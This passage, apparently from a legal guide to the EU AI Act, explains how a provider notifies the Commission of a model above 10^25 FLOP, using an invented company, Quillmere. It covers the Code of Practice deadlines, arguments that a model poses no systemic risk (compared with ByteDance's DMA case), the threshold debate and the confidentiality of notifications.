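If digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, the regulation allows registered mail, and hand delivery if the post fails too. A provider that can't get into EU SEND on the last day should email the PDF to the AI Office's mailbox, keep a screenshot of the error and file properly as soon as it can. The email wouldn't replace the filing, but it would show that the provider tried to file on time.

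An authorised representative can do all of this for a provider outside the EU. But the provider still has the duty to notify, so if the representative files late, the provider has notified late. The two should agree in advance who registers for EU SEND, who signs and who keeps the acknowledgement of receipt.

### Mistakes that are easy to make

Counting only pre-training compute is the most serious mistake, because it can lead a provider not to file at all, as it would for Quillmere.

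Chip-hours cannot replace a FLOP figure, because the same number of chip-hours can fall on either side of the threshold depending on utilisation. For example, running 8,000 chips for 60 days takes about 11.5 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s, that is 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 60%. Chip-hours belong in the method statement, along with the peak speed and the utilisation.

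A provider might also send a figure without stating its uncertainty. The guidelines don't expressly require the notification to include the uncertainty, but they do require the provider to describe its approximations, and an approximation is hard to judge without a range. One sentence is enough to give that range.

Quillmere's two weeks to notify the Commission end on 25 January. If it waited until its release on 1 June, as a company used to filing paperwork at launch might, it would be more than four months late.

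### Updating or correcting the estimate

Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set out a procedure for changing a notification. A provider whose plans change therefore has to decide for itself when it needs to tell the AI Office.

The 30% margin is a reasonable guide to when to send an update. If Quillmere trains for a little longer and ends at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, its original estimate was accurate enough, and it can put the new figure in its technical documentation. If it extends the reinforcement learning and expects 1.4 × 10^25, that is about 36% above the estimate, so Quillmere should send an update.

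The provider should also write to the Office if the original figure was already wrong when filed and the error affects something the Office might rely on, even if the error is less than 30%. Suppose Quillmere discovers that its logs had missed many of the synthetic samples it discarded. The corrected total is higher, so the model stays above the threshold and its classification doesn't change, but the method statement Quillmere filed is false.

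A correction can be three sentences long. The provider should identify the original notification by date, give the old and new figures, and explain whether the plan changed or the calculation was wrong. It should send the correction through EU SEND so that both documents are in the same place.

Suppose instead that Quillmere cuts pre-training to 13 trillion tokens. The total falls to 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. The presumption depends on the compute, not the notification, so notifying in good faith doesn't put a model in the systemic-risk tier. Quillmere should send the new estimate and ask the Office to confirm that it no longer regards the model as notified. It would be unwise to stop its safety work before the Office answers, since one more round of training could still make a model this close exceed the threshold.

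### The duties under Article 55

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission, the evaluation must include adversarial testing (red-teaming), incident reports must reach the AI Office without undue delay, and the security measures must also cover the hardware.

According to the guidelines, these duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), whether or not the provider has notified the Commission. Quillmere's model will have used 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP when reinforcement learning begins, so on a strict reading the duties would start only in the last stage of training. But the Commission also expects providers to assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including pre-training. Quillmere already knows that the run is set to pass 10^25 FLOP, so it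 should have the security measures in place on 1 February.

### The Code of Practice deadlines

For companies that follow the Code of Practice, the notification does trigger a deadline. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to have a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risks. The signatory must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. Within five business days of confirming it, the signatory must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy.

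Both limits apply, so the company has to meet the earlier one. The four-week limit comes first if the release is more than six weeks after the notification, as it will be for most planned runs. If a company notices late that its model has crossed the threshold and wants to release it three weeks after notifying, it has only one week to confirm its Framework.

For Quillmere, the dates would be:

| Date | Step |
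|---|---|
| 14 January 2027 | Quillmere notifies the Commission |
| 11 February | Last day to confirm the Framework |
| 18 February | Last day to give the AI Office access, if Quillmere confirmed the Framework on 11 February |
| 1 June | EU release, and Model Report due |
| 22 June | Latest date for the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts a delay |

"Confirmed" means that the document has all the approvals that the company's own rules require. If Quillmere's board has to approve it and next meets in March, the document can't be confirmed before then, a problem Quillmere could have foreseen in January.

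The four weeks start from the notification, not from the event that made it necessary. A company that notifies on day three therefore has to finish its Framework eleven days sooner than one that waits until day fourteen. This gives companies a slight incentive to delay, which is odd in a system built on early warning. It is better to begin the Framework before the training run and notify promptly.

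Four weeks is a short time for a company to write a Framework from scratch. The Framework has to set out when the company will run extra tests during development and who is responsible for each risk. It also has to define tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, describe the safeguards needed at each tier, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a starting point. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the Code and released it into the public domain, but warns that it may not fully meet the Code's requirements. A company that already has a Framework from an earlier model should only need to check whether the new model calls for an update.

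Before release, the signatory also writes a Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and includes the test results. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model is on the market. The signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. If the model is among the signatory's most capable, the signatory generally has to update the report at least every six months.

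Incident reports have their own deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. Samwald and colleagues allow two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines can apply long before release. If someone stole the weights of Quillmere's half-trained model in March, Quillmere would have five days from learning of the theft to report it.

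### Providers that haven't signed the Code

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the Framework deadlines. Meta isn't on the list.

A company that hasn't signed the Code has no four-week deadline, but it must still meet the Article 55 duties and report to the AI Office how it does so. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about what they do. The guidelines give no date for the report, but a company that sends it within the five weeks or so that signatories have would be hard to criticise.

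Signing the Code doesn't replace the notification. The Code covers Articles 53 and 55, so a signatory that never notifies still breaches Article 52, however good its Framework is.

### Talking to the AI Office

After a notification, the provider will mostly deal with the AI Office through "technical compliance dialogues", in which the Office's staff discuss with the provider how it assesses and mitigates risks and where it should improve. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page, the Office has held these dialogues since 2025 and regards them as its preferred first tool for assessing compliance. It planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after its enforcement powers began in August 2026, and to use those powers where the dialogues aren't enough.

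In its guidelines, the Commission also encourages providers to cooperate informally while they train a model. Quillmere could use the two and a half weeks between its notification and the start of pre-training to ask whether the Office agrees with how it counted rollouts, and which tests the Office would like to see before June. The test plan will be easy to change in January, but a change in May could delay the release.

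## Arguing that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk

Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets a provider argue in its notification to the Commission that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The provider can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

Most providers that argue this will claim that their model lacks high-impact capabilities because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them can't pose such risks. A provider could also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines allow for both arguments but give no example of a highly capable model without systemic risk.

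A video generator may come closest to being a model above the threshold that poses no systemic risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model can be among the best at making videos and still be unable to write malware or explain chemistry. Its provider would therefore have a good case if the Commission compared it with leading language models rather than other video models, but the Commission hasn't explained which comparison it would make. Convincing fake videos can also do harm at scale, so the provider would struggle to show that a leading video model poses no systemic risk.

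### What evidence to send

The Commission asks for whatever the provider knows about the model's capabilities when it notifies, including benchmark results. If the model doesn't exist yet, the provider should send forecasts. The Commission also strongly advises providers to add technical details that bear on capability. It doesn't explain how each item helps, but the likely reasons are these:

| Evidence | How it could support the argument |
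|---|---|
| Benchmark results, actual or forecast | They compare the model directly with the leading ones |
| Scaling analyses | They show where a forecast comes from |
| Architecture and number of parameters | A small model usually stores less knowledge |
| Number of training examples, data selection and processing | Narrow data can explain weak results elsewhere |
| Training techniques | A model with little reinforcement learning will probably reason less well |
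| Input and output modalities, such as text or video | A model that can't produce text or code can do fewer kinds of harm |
| Expected tool use | A model that can't browse or run code needs more human help |
| Expected context length, or how much text the model can take in at once | A short context makes long tasks harder |

These arguments are due with the notification, often before training starts. In the earlier example, management approves a run on 7 September and training starts on 5 October. The company has to file its arguments by 21 September, when it has no model to test.

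A company can support its argument with a scaling analysis. It trains several small models in the same way, tests them, and extends the trend to the planned size. Suppose models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 31%, 42% and 53% on a test. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 11 points, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP should score about 67%. If the leading models score 90%, the company has a good argument, at least on that test.

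Scores rarely rise in a straight line with compute, and Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves to them. Small models trained without reinforcement learning are also a poor guide to a large one that will have a lot of it. The company should put the small models through the later training stages too, and give a range instead of a single score. It should do this before management approves the run, because two weeks is a short time to train and test three models.

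The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification", but a model planned today may come out a year from now, when the leading models will be better. If the company expects its model to match today's best models, the argument that it poses no systemic risk fails under the Commission's wording, even if the model will be well behind by its release. This seems harsh, since a model can't harm anyone before it exists. The company should also forecast the leading models' scores on the release date and ask the Commission to consider both comparisons.

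### Why safety measures don't count

The Commission won't accept the argument that existing or planned safeguards make a capable model safe. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. If good safeguards were enough to remove a model from the systemic-risk category, its provider would then have no duty under Article 55 to maintain or test them. Safeguards also fail. Users find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to train the refusals away.

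A provider might object that safety training changes the model's weights, so its effects are among the model's "specific characteristics". That is a fair reading of the phrase alone, but it fits badly with the rest of the Act, which makes mitigation a duty of providers of models with systemic risk. The provider can still count the safeguards towards its Article 55 duties.

Data filtering is harder to classify. If a developer removes virology texts before training, the model may never learn the subject, which looks more like a missing capability than a safeguard. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that can bear on capability, so the provider should mention it. But filtering out virology would show a gap in only one field, and a model that matched the leading models in everything else would presumably still have high-impact capabilities.

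### How the Commission decides

A provider that tries to rebut the presumption bears the burden of proof, and the Commission asks whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word isn't in Article 52, but it is in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on very large online platforms, and the Commission seems to have borrowed it from there. The Commission's sentence on the burden of proof is also almost identical to one in recital 23 of the DMA.

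Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision so that it can respond. The Commission also gives the provider access to its file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy. It bases these rights on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It doesn't promise an oral hearing, so the provider will probably have to respond in writing. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

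Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's decision. A provider can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul a rejection.

As of early December 2026, no decision accepting or rejecting such arguments appears to be public. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish these decisions, so providers may have to prepare their arguments without an example for some time.

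### What filing the arguments changes

All of a provider's duties continue to apply after it files arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it only confirms that the model is in the systemic-risk category. If it accepts them, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider, but they still apply to the period before that. A provider that ignored a serious incident while waiting for the decision could still be in breach.

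The Commission could accept a provider's arguments about a planned model before most of the duties begin. Quillmere, the invented company from the model notification, would notify on 14 January 2027 and pass 10^25 FLOP only during reinforcement learning. If the Commission accepted its arguments in March, the duties that begin at the threshold might never apply. But if Quillmere had signed the Code of Practice, it would have to confirm its Safety and Security Framework by 11 February, probably before it had an answer.

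After the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider has to notify it again if it learns that the facts behind the acceptance have changed substantially or will do so, or that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. For example, a company that forecast a score of 67% for a model without tools would have to notify again if the finished model scored 85%, or if the company decided to give it web access and more reinforcement learning. The Commission can then reject the arguments it had accepted. It can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria.

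A provider whose arguments fail has no clear way to have the classification reviewed later. Article 52(5) lets providers request a reassessment six months after designation, but only for models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4), not for models classified as having systemic risk because of their compute. The Commission expects the level of high-impact capabilities to rise over time, so a model near the top in 2026 may be mediocre by 2028, and its provider would still have no written procedure for removing the classification. The provider could send new evidence to the AI Office anyway, and the Commission would have little reason to ignore it, but Article 52 doesn't oblige the Commission to reconsider.

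### ByteDance's attempt under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA puts special duties on "gatekeepers", platforms that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion or has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and if its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years. As under the AI Act, a company above the thresholds must notify the Commission and may attach arguments that it is an exception.

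ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and attached such arguments. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper on 5 September. ByteDance sued, and the General Court (2024) dismissed the case (T-1077/23) the following July.

ByteDance made three main arguments, according to *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment. First, it argued that its market value came mostly from China and that its EU turnover was low. The judges replied that its market value and its many EU users reflected its financial capacity and its potential to earn money from those users. Second, it said that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram and that many of its users also used other networks. The judges found that TikTok had quickly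 grown to half the size of either and that young users spent more time on it than on other networks. Third, ByteDance called itself a challenger whose rivals had successfully copied TikTok, but the judges found that it had strengthened its position despite the copies. The Commission made some errors, but they didn't change the outcome.

ByteDance argued that raising doubts about the presumption should be enough to make the Commission investigate further. The General Court instead required arguments that call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility". It didn't require a company to refute the presumption conclusively, and it allowed non-numerical evidence that relates directly to the presumption.

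ByteDance appealed, and the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, heard the case in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). In October, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court, proposed dismissing the appeal. Biondi would keep the General Court's standard and wants arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", according to Schrepel's *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026). The Court had asked for an opinion on only part of the appeal and doesn't have to follow it. The standard also has little history. Schrepel searched 1,061 EU judgments for its phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling.

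### How far the comparison holds

The two laws are worded so similarly that a court would probably start from ByteDance's case if an AI provider sued. A provider should therefore expect to need strong evidence, not just doubts about the link between compute and capability.

But the DMA has a stage that the AI Act lacks. If a company's arguments manifestly call the presumption into question, the Commission can open a market investigation before it decides, and Biondi thinks it must. On the guidelines' wording, a provider under the AI Act that meets the "manifestly" test should succeed on that basis alone. The Commission might instead demand more proof because it cannot check the arguments at a later stage, and it could point to Article 52(3), under which it considers whether the provider was able to "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risks.

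Being behind the leaders is also a much better argument under the AI Act than under the DMA. Under the AI Act, it matters whether a model matches the most advanced ones. A platform doesn't have to be among the largest to be an important gateway under the DMA, so TikTok could be one at half the size of Facebook. The DMA also limits the evidence to what relates directly to its thresholds, while the Commission has said that it will consider anything that influences an AI model's capabilities.

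The comparison is weakest on timing because ByteDance was arguing about a service with years of user data, while an AI provider may have only a forecast. According to Schrepel, Biondi also thinks a company must send all its rebuttal evidence with the notification. If a court read Article 52(2) equally strictly, a provider that notified before training could never add the finished model's test results. That would make little sense, and the provider should say in its filing that it will send the results once it has them.

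A provider that sues will probably have to comply with its duties in the meantime. The law firm Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling* reports that the General Court refused ByteDance's request to suspend its duties under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) during its case, though ByteDance argued that they would cause serious and irreparable harm.

### A model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company plans an ordinary language model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for release in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about the same amount. For models released in the first half of 2025, it estimates 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, which is 23 times the company's planned compute, and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, though it calls the Claude estimate speculative. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the compute of the largest training run grows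 4.6-fold a year. If that trend has held, the company's model would use less than 1% of the compute of today's largest.

The compute gap won't be enough by itself to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Training methods improve, so the model should be much better than GPT-4 was. If the company distils it from a leading model, it might come close to that model's capabilities, even though the 2 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't include the leading model's training compute. Even without distillation, compute predicts capability only roughly. When Epoch AI tried to infer models' training compute from their benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Still, an error of that size is small compared with a gap of 23 times or more.

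The company should forecast its model's scores on several difficult benchmarks and compare them with the scores of named leading models. Easy benchmarks would not show the gap between models, because every model scores near 100% on them. The forecasts should cover the fields where a model could do the most damage, such as hacking and biology. The company should also disclose any distillation. If it left out the tests on which its model does well, the Commission could point to the kind of weakness in its argument that Biondi describes.

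The Commission takes the size of the excess into account, so it could reply that the model is at twice the threshold. It could also rely on the word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) and argue that this model is hardly an exception if dozens of models above 10^25 FLOP are now less capable than the leading ones. That would be a poor reason to reject the arguments, because the number of other weak models doesn't make this one more capable. According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of the same word "unfortunate".

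If the company can show that its model is far behind the most advanced models on every relevant test, its argument should succeed under the Act's definition. The argument would probably fail if the model were only a few points behind, or if it matched the leaders at something as important as programming. Between these cases, the result depends on how many models count as "the most advanced", which the Commission hasn't settled. For example, a model that ranks thirtieth in the world is clearly behind the top three but may be ahead of most models above the threshold.

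### Whether the threshold catches too many models

Epoch AI has identified 33 public models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Its list ends around mid-2025, so the number must be higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

The main criticism is that the threshold has stayed the same while the most advanced models, which the Act is aimed at, keep changing. Bertuzzi describes the threshold as reflecting the technology of 2023, when a model like GPT-4 was at the frontier. Each year it covers more models that are well behind the frontier. Their providers have to assess and mitigate systemic risks that the models may not pose, or else meet a high standard of proof to show that the models don't pose them, possibly before training has begun. The AI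 Office also has to spend time on these models that it could spend on the strongest ones.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would help for only a few years. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its more extreme scenarios for 2027 gave 10 and 80. It concluded that a regulator that relies on compute must either deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

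The case for a simple early trigger is still strong. A compute estimate is available before training and, unlike benchmark results, doesn't depend on which tests a company chooses. In explaining its lower figure of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present. An unnecessary notification requires a company to write only a couple of pages, a small burden compared with the harm that missing a dangerous model could cause.

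A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 will be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023. A model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when other models overtake it. This is probably the best argument for leaving the threshold where it is, although the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is much easier to justify for the notification than for the heavier duties under Article 55, but the same condition triggers both. Keeping the notification at 10^25 while raising the threshold for the other duties would probably require a change to the Act. Without changing the Act, the Commission could publish benchmark scores below which it would normally accept a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission would still get its early warning, and companies with mid-range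 models would know what they had to prove.

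## Confidentiality of notifications and the public list of models

A notification can contain company secrets. Quillmere's notification would show, more than four months before the release, that the company is training a new model, how large the model is and when it will reach Europe. A competitor who saw it could bring forward its own launch, or learn from the method line how much data Quillmere uses for a model of that size. If a provider describes its hardware instead, a reader can work out roughly what the run costs. For example, 8,000 chips running for 60 days would cost about $23 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If the provider is publicly traded, anyone who saw the notification early could profit by trading its shares.

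The model's existence and release date become public at launch, but its size and the make-up of its training data can stay secret for years.

### What protects a notification

The main protection is Article 78 of the AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. It requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in that work, in particular trade secrets and confidential business information. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds public and national security to the interests to be protected, and gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities as the aim.

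Articles 53 and 55 refer to Article 78 for the confidentiality of the information they cover, but Article 52 doesn't do so for notifications. This shouldn't matter, because Article 78 applies to everything the authorities obtain while carrying out their tasks under the Act. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

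Article 78(2) also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it once they no longer need it. A provider can likewise leave out anything the notification doesn't require.

The AI Office's staff also have a personal duty of secrecy. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, including information about companies and their costs, even after they leave the job. EU SEND protects the file with encryption while it is being sent to the Office.

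### Who else may see it

Article 78 doesn't confine a notification to the AI Office. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and they might need the compute estimate. Under Article 3 of the Commission's 2026 implementing regulation, these experts must keep what they see confidential and comply with Article 339. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's information security and consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract with a competitor doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the provider can raise it with the Commission. The regulation sets no waiting period before an expert can work for a competitor. If one does, the provider depends on the expert's continuing duty of secrecy.

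The scientific panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its members have no general right to read notifications. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act, explains that the Commission may request information from a provider on the panel's behalf where necessary and proportionate. The names of notified models would be useful to the panel because one of its tasks is to alert the AI Office to systemic-risk models. Without the names, it could spend time on a model the Office already knows about.

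If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply that information, according to the Future of Life Institute. A notification for a model still in training would rarely help, because such an investigation concerns an existing system. The authority must also follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78, but once it holds a copy of a notification, someone could request it under national freedom-of-information law.

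### A request for a copy

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) gives EU citizens, EU residents and organisations with a registered office in the EU the right to request documents from the Commission. The right covers documents the Commission receives as well as those it writes, and applicants don't have to give a reason. A competitor's Irish subsidiary therefore has the same right as a journalist. Article 78 doesn't rule out such requests, because it requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and the access regulation is Union law.

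Suppose a journalist in Berlin asks for every notification under Article 52(1) on Monday 1 March 2027, and the Commission registers the request that day. The Commission has 15 working days to answer, until 22 March, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the journalist has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider, and the same time limits apply to its second answer. After a second refusal, the journalist can go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. If both the journalist and the Commission use all the time allowed, the second answer would come after Quillmere's release on 1 June, when Quillmere has much less to protect.

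The Commission must consult Quillmere before deciding whether to release the document, unless the answer is already clear. Quillmere can object but has no veto. Quillmere should reply with reasons tied to the exceptions in Article 4 of the access regulation, since a general plea for secrecy gives the Commission little basis for withholding the document.

Quillmere's best exception is the one for commercial interests. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine those interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Quillmere can easily explain the harm before the release, but afterwards it has to explain what a competitor would still learn from the disclosure. The exceptions apply only as long as the document's content justifies them, normally for at most 30 years, though commercial secrets can stay protected for longer.

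The exception for inspections, investigations and audits fits less well, because receiving a routine notification isn't obviously an investigation, although it becomes part of one if the Commission starts to examine whether the provider notified on time. If Quillmere had also argued that its model poses no systemic risk, the Commission could refuse access to those arguments while it was still deciding, but only if disclosure would *seriously* undermine its decision-making. It must also withhold anything whose disclosure would undermine public security or privacy, regardless of any public interest in disclosure.

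The Commission might not have to examine each notification separately before refusing to disclose it. For some kinds of file, the Court of Justice lets it presume that disclosure would do harm. In *Sea Handling v Commission* (2016), the presumption covered a file on state aid, including the complaint that had started the investigation. In *Sweden v Commission* C-562/14 (2017), it covered files from EU Pilot, an informal procedure in which the Commission discusses a possible breach of EU law with a member state before opening a formal case. The AI Office's compliance dialogues with providers look rather similar to EU Pilot.

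Merger files are the closest comparison, because merging companies also have to tell the Commission about secret plans in advance. In *Agrofert* (2012), the Court accepted a presumption against disclosure for the documents that companies exchange with the Commission in merger cases. Lenaerts, a judge at the Court, asked whether someone could get around the limits in competition law by relying on the general access regulation. Merger law opens the file, in principle, only to the parties directly involved, and that restriction would have little effect if any competitor could obtain the same documents with an ordinary request.

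This reasoning should protect the files in AI Act fining cases, because the 2026 implementing regulation restricts access to them in a similar way. It applies less strongly to a routine notification, which no comparable access rules cover. Article 78 should still help, since the European Ombudsman (2025) advises that EU institutions must take some sector-specific confidentiality rules into account when applying the access regulation. But a careful provider should prepare for the Commission to go through its notification line by line.

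The journalist could still argue that an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Wyatt's *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* critically examines how the Court has interpreted this test, and its title suggests that applicants can expect little from it. A general appeal to transparency is usually not enough. The argument would be stronger after a serious incident, if the journalist wanted to know whether the provider had ever notified the model involved. Even then, the Commission could meet that interest by releasing the notification date and withholding the technical details.

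If the journalist asks for a single company's notification, such as "Quillmere's notification of its next model", and the Commission refuses because of commercial interests, the refusal confirms that the notification exists. The access regulation requires the Commission to word its reasons for refusing access to classified documents so that they don't harm the protected interest, but it has no such express rule for unclassified documents. The Commission could reply that the commercial interests exception would cover any such notification, without confirming that it has one, but it isn't clear that a court would accept this.

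### Marking the secrets

If an exception covers only parts of a document, the Commission has to release the rest. Providers therefore benefit from marking the secret parts when they file, although neither Article 52 nor the guidelines require this. They could use the format set out in the rules for fining cases: a full version, a version with the secrets blacked out, and a short description of each redaction with the reason for it.

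Quillmere could mark its notification like this:

| Information | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line and legal basis | Not secret | Not secret |
| Company name | Secret, because it reveals that Quillmere is training a large model | Not secret |
| Model name and release date | Secret | Not secret |
| Compute estimate | Secret | Hard to defend, since outsiders can often estimate it |
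| Parameters, tokens and synthetic data | Secret | Secret until Quillmere publishes them |
| Names and telephone numbers | Personal data | Personal data |

In the redacted version, Quillmere could replace the number of parameters with "[number of parameters]" and add the explanation "Quillmere has not published this. A competitor could use it to estimate what the model costs to run." Quillmere should also put the date 1 June 2027 next to any information that will stop being secret at release. Including a date makes its other confidentiality claims more believable and saves the Commission from having to ask again.

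Marking an entire notification as a permanent trade secret would be a mistake. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcing the AI Act, and the Commission has little reason to trust a provider that claims confidentiality even for public information, such as the citation of Article 52. The trade secrets directive also protects information only if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company can hardly claim secrecy for a number that its chief scientist has mentioned in a podcast.

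### When the Commission opens fining proceedings

A provider that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence, which may include other companies' documents. For example, if the Commission accused one of Quillmere's competitors of leaving rollouts out of its compute estimate, it could add Quillmere's notification to the file to show that another company counted them. Articles 8 and 9 of the Commission's implementing regulation would then determine what the competitor could see.

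The competitor gets access only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. It can then request the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets removed. Its own staff would see Quillmere's notification only in this redacted form.

The Commission gives a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts unredacted access to the whole file. They can't be employees of the competitor, they may not pass on what they read, and they may use it only for the case and related ones. If one of them takes a job with the competitor, or with another company in the same markets, during the investigation or within three years after it ends, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

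Despite these strict rules, outside advisers paid by a competitor can still read Quillmere's parameter count. In exceptional circumstances, the regulation allows the Commission to withhold or redact a document even from these advisers, if the likely harm to Quillmere outweighs the document's importance for the competitor's defence. A number irrelevant to the accusation would be a good candidate for redaction.

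The Commission can ask Quillmere to identify its secrets, justify each one and supply a redacted version by a set date. If Quillmere doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A provider that marked the secrets in its notification when it filed will have most of this ready.

If the Commission disagrees with a confidentiality claim, it tells the company that it intends to disclose the information, and the company has one week to object. After an objection, the Commission can still order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the company of the decision before disclosing the information. This gives the company just enough time to ask the General Court to suspend the decision. Because a missed email could cause a company to lose its chance to object, the contact named in the notification shouldn't be a single person who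 might be away.

### The list under Article 52(6)

Article 52(6) of the AI Act also requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets.

The article doesn't specify what the list should contain or when the first version is due. Listing each model's name and provider would probably be enough. The article doesn't require the Commission to publish the compute estimate, the method or the date of the notification.

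Planned models are the main difficulty. If the Commission added Quillmere's model to the list in January 2027, it would reveal the model before Quillmere did. The protection for business secrets should allow the Commission to wait until the release. After that, a provider would struggle to argue that the listing itself is a secret, since it shows only that the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

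A model that isn't on the list can still be a systemic-risk model, because the list doesn't determine the classification. A model whose provider is contesting the classification belongs on the list until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published the list of models. In October, its online text of Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to any list. The Commission also didn't mention the list in its July press release on the start of enforcement, though it did announce a list of more than 180 signatories to a different code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content. It could have put the list of models on another page, so a company that needs it can ask the AI Office.

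The Commission has been discreet about individual models in other ways. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September the Commission wouldn't say which model versions are available in the EU, and didn't say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the more than 30 providers that had received formal requests for information.

There are practical reasons to delay publishing the list. Providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a list based on notifications would have large gaps. Many models would also come off the list if the Commission raised the threshold. But the duty to publish has applied for sixteen months, and Article 52(6) doesn't let the Commission wait until the list is complete. It could publish a short list and add to it.

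In the meantime, someone could use the access regulation to ask for the AI Office's internal list of notified models. The Commission doesn't have to create a document for an applicant, but according to the European Ombudsman, the right of access covers the contents of a database if ordinary users can extract them with its existing software. If the Office keeps its notifications in a spreadsheet, the Commission would find it hard to refuse to name the models that are already on the market.

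### How much should be public

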